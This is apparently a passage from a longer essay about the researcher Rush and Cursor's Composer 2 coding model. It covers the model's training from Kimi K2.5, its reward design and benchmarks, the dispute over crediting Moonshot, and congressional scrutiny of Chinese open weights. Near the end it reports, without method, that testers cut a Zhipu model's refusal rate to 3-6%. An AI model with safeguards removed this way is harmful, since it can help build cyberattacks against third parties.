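Cursor is a code editor with a built-in language model. A programmer describes a change in plain English, and the model acts as an agent, searching the project, editing files and running commands to make the change. Cursor's maker, Anysphere, offers its own models, called Composer, alongside other companies' models. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists Rush as one of 54 contributors. The list confirms that he worked on the model but doesn't show what he did.

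Composer 2, released in March 2026, bears on Rush's 2022 hope that large companies would not be the only ones able to build language models. Anysphere built it by further training another company's open weights, and did not release the resulting weights.

### From Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2

The starting point was Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In this mixture-of-experts model, many of the weights sit in separate blocks, called experts, and a small component sends each token to a few of them. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion, about 3%, per token, so it takes much less compute to run than its size suggests.

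The Cursor Research Team also tested two other Chinese models, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Kimi K2.5 did best on factual questions about programming, scoring 83.2% against 79.2% for GLM-5 and 68.9% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek did better on the other two tests, which involved working out a file's contents after a long series of edits and predicting the text of Cursor's private code. The team chose Kimi for its general strength and because it ran efficiently on Cursor's systems.

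Cursor's own training began with continued pretraining, mostly on code. To test whether this stage helped, the team gave copies of a much smaller open-weight model, Qwen3-Coder, three different amounts of continued pretraining, then trained each with the same reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards during reinforcement learning.

In reinforcement learning, the system takes a coding problem, lets the model attempt it several times in a simulated Cursor session, scores each attempt, and adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. An attempt's "advantage" is its reward minus the average for the group:

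Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)

GRPO, a method that DeepSeek's researchers published, also divides this by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Cursor's team left the division out. Suppose one of four attempts succeeds, so the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75. If all four succeed and one has slightly tidier code, the rewards might be 1, 1, 1 and 1.01. The tidiest attempt then has an advantage of 0.0075, a hundredth as large. With the division, both advantages become about 1.73, so the model learns as much from a trivial difference in style as from the difference between working and broken code.

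The reward also includes a penalty for length:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x combines the tokens, tool calls and turns that an attempt uses, while k and q set the shape of the curve. If k is 1 and q is ½, going from 0 to 3 units adds 2 to the penalty, but going from 99 to 102 adds only 0.3. An extra step therefore adds much more to the penalty on a quick fix than on a job that takes hundreds of steps.

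Long jobs produce more text than the model can take in at once, so Composer 2 pauses to summarize its work, then continues from the summary. The reward at the end of the job also applies to the summaries, so training discourages ones that leave out something the model needed later.

### How good was it?

The team compared Composer 2 with its base model and with the leading closed models of March 2026. The scores below are percentages, and those in brackets are the developers' own figures. The first Terminal-Bench score for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from a public leaderboard, and the other unbracketed scores come from Cursor's tests.

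| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 (77.8) | 58.0 (65.4) |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

SWE-bench Multilingual mostly tests whether a model can fix reported bugs in public software projects. Terminal-Bench uses command-line tasks, including puzzles such as computing chess moves. CursorBench uses tasks from the working sessions of Cursor's engineers. Its requests are short and often vague, and a typical solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in the SWE-bench tests.

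Cursor's training clearly helped, but the size of the gain depends on the test. Composer 2 beat its base model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, by 25 points on CursorBench. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it was less than one point above the score Moonshot had reported for Kimi K2.5. CursorBench, where the gain was largest, is built from the kind of session Composer was trained for, and only Cursor can run it. Cursor meant to specialize the model, and a private test can't leak into anyone's training data, but outsiders can't verify the score.

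These scores are now old. Composer 2.5 followed in May and scored 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual and 69.3% on Terminal-Bench, according to handyai's *Model Drop*. Grok 4.6, which Cursor called an early look at what it could build with SpaceX, came out on 12 August.

### The missing credit

Cursor's launch announcement for Composer 2 did not mention Kimi. A developer who posts as Fynn sent Cursor's traffic through a debugging server and found the model's internal name, which included "kimi-k2p5-rl". Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, confirmed the connection within hours, and the cofounder Aman Sanger acknowledged that omitting Kimi was a mistake, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* names Kimi K2.5, but one of its references has an access date of 24 March, several days after the news came out. Cursor's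 announcement of the next version, *Composer 2.5*, also named the base model.

Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on 20 March, and described this kind of use as "the open model ecosystem we love to support". It added that Cursor had access through an authorized commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, which hosts models.

Kimi K2.5 has an MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell software freely, with one extra condition. If a product has more than 100 million monthly users or earns more than $20 million a month, its owner must prominently display "Kimi K2.5" in the interface. A commenter quoted the clause in *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model*, an online discussion of the release. VentureBeat suggested that Cursor may not have met this condition at first. Moonshot called Cursor's access authorized but didn't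 mention the display, so its statement doesn't settle whether Cursor complied. The clause did not require Cursor to release its own weights.

Robinson and Sanger gave the company's explanations. Rush does not appear to have commented publicly on the omission, and there is no sign that he had a say in the announcement.

### What can other people repeat?

Anysphere does not appear to have released Composer's weights or training data. DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists Composer 2.5 as available only through Cursor, with its additional training data undisclosed. For Composer 2, the division is roughly this:

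| Part | What outsiders have | What Cursor has kept |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Kimi K2.5's weights | Nothing |
| Continued pretraining | The stages, optimizer and number format | The text it trained on |
| Reinforcement learning | The algorithm and the form of some rewards | The tasks and many of the settings, such as k and q |
| Software | Some low-level routines | The full training system and the simulated Cursor sessions |
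| Tests | Two public benchmarks and two sample CursorBench tasks | The rest of CursorBench |
| Finished model | Paid access | The weights |

The low-level routines are useful to other developers. Cursor's programmers added fast matrix multiplication for Nvidia chips to ThunderKittens, a public library developed with a Stanford group. They also helped write part of FlashAttention, public code that speeds up the attention step.

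The *Composer 2 Technical Report* also records practical problems. Nvidia's chips offer a fast, slightly inexact way to divide numbers. When the team used it with a four-bit number format, training broke down after about a hundred steps, but using it with an eight-bit format caused no harm. This is the same sort of detail as the comment about starting weights in *The Annotated Transformer*, and another team could avoid the failure by reading about it.

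Outsiders can't check the more interesting scientific result, because the tests and Composer 2's weights are private. Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve on some tries. If so, its average score should rise while its best result out of many attempts stays flat. Cursor's team found that both rose, which suggests that Composer 2 had learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

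### A shared base and a private product

Composer 2 is good evidence for the value of open weights. Cursor, which had no large pretraining run of its own, turned a trillion-parameter open-weight model into one that could compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's at coding. Access through a programming interface would not have been enough, because the team updated all of the model's weights.

Composer 2 still took a lot of computing to train, though. Robinson said that only about a quarter of it went into the Kimi base, and Cursor's own training accounted for the rest. That would mean Cursor used about three times as much computing as Moonshot had used on the base. He gave this figure while answering the charge that Composer 2 was just Kimi with some extra training, and the team published no totals that would let others check it. Still, the training ran across three regions, a far larger job than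 Zephyr's. Open weights let a start-up valued at $29.3 billion compete, but they did not put a model like this within reach of a university group, which is what Rush and Potts had been discussing.

The complaint against Cursor is that it built on open work but kept its own product closed, which is true of the model. Rivals can build on Kimi, as Cursor did, but not on Composer. If every company that built on an open model did this, they would repeat one another's work, and the supply of open models would depend on the few developers still willing to release them. Composer 2 did little to solve the problem Rush had raised in 2022 of who would keep training new open models.

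But Moonshot chose a licence that allows closed products, and it was pleased with Cursor's. Cursor also published a fairly detailed method and some of the code. The criticism about credit is stronger, because credit was almost the only thing Moonshot had asked for in return, and Cursor left it out until somebody noticed.

None of this establishes what Rush thinks. Composer 2 came with much less runnable code than his own project, *The Annotated Transformer*, but Composer 2 was his employer's project.

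### Depending on other companies

Cursor relied on other suppliers besides Moonshot. Fireworks AI ran the copies of the model that produced attempts during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI supplied models that customers could use in the editor. In April 2026 Cursor announced a partnership with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to speed up its training. SpaceX then bought Cursor in a $60 billion all-stock deal, described in *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* (Constantin, 2026). When the sale closed in August, Cursor said it would have access to the world's largest fleet of graphics processors. Rush left ten days later, though the timing alone is not evidence of why.

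Four days after that, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, because Musk's companies had violated contracts before. Moonshot could not have withdrawn Kimi K2.5 like this, since Cursor could keep its copy of the weights. A developer's inability to withdraw open weights is a problem when someone misuses them, but it protects people who build on them.

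Political pressure can still drive a company away from open models. On 29 April two House committees wrote to Anysphere and Airbnb to ask why they had chosen Chinese models, as Jones (2026) reported in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. In findings published on 20 November, the committees wrote that Anysphere "plans to explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Constantin (2026), in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*. The committees gave no decision or timetable, and Rush had left almost three months earlier.

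The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner committee worry that a company can download a model, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing its origin. Composer 2 fits that description, at least for the hours before Fynn's discovery. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the committees also cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. This doesn't show that Composer has the same fault, but its weights are closed, so outsiders can check only by using the product.

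Some of the committees' evidence applies to open weights from any country. A new model from the Chinese company Zhipu refused about 95% of harmful requests until testers reduced that to between 3% and 6%, at an estimated cost of $4,400. That is a more serious example of the problem with safeguards than Zephyr, because the Zhipu model can also build complete cyberattacks by itself.

Even so, the committees' 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative and a standard for recording where models come from, as Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. In the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. A public initiative might resemble the intermediate organization Rush wanted in 2022, though the committees want to compete with China.

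Cursor may not need an American equivalent of Moonshot's Kimi. When it announced Composer 2.5 in May, Cursor said it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much computing in total. That model could end Cursor's dependence on Moonshot, but it would tie the company more closely to SpaceX. Other start-ups would also find this approach much harder to follow, because the cluster has the computing power of a million Nvidia H100 processors.
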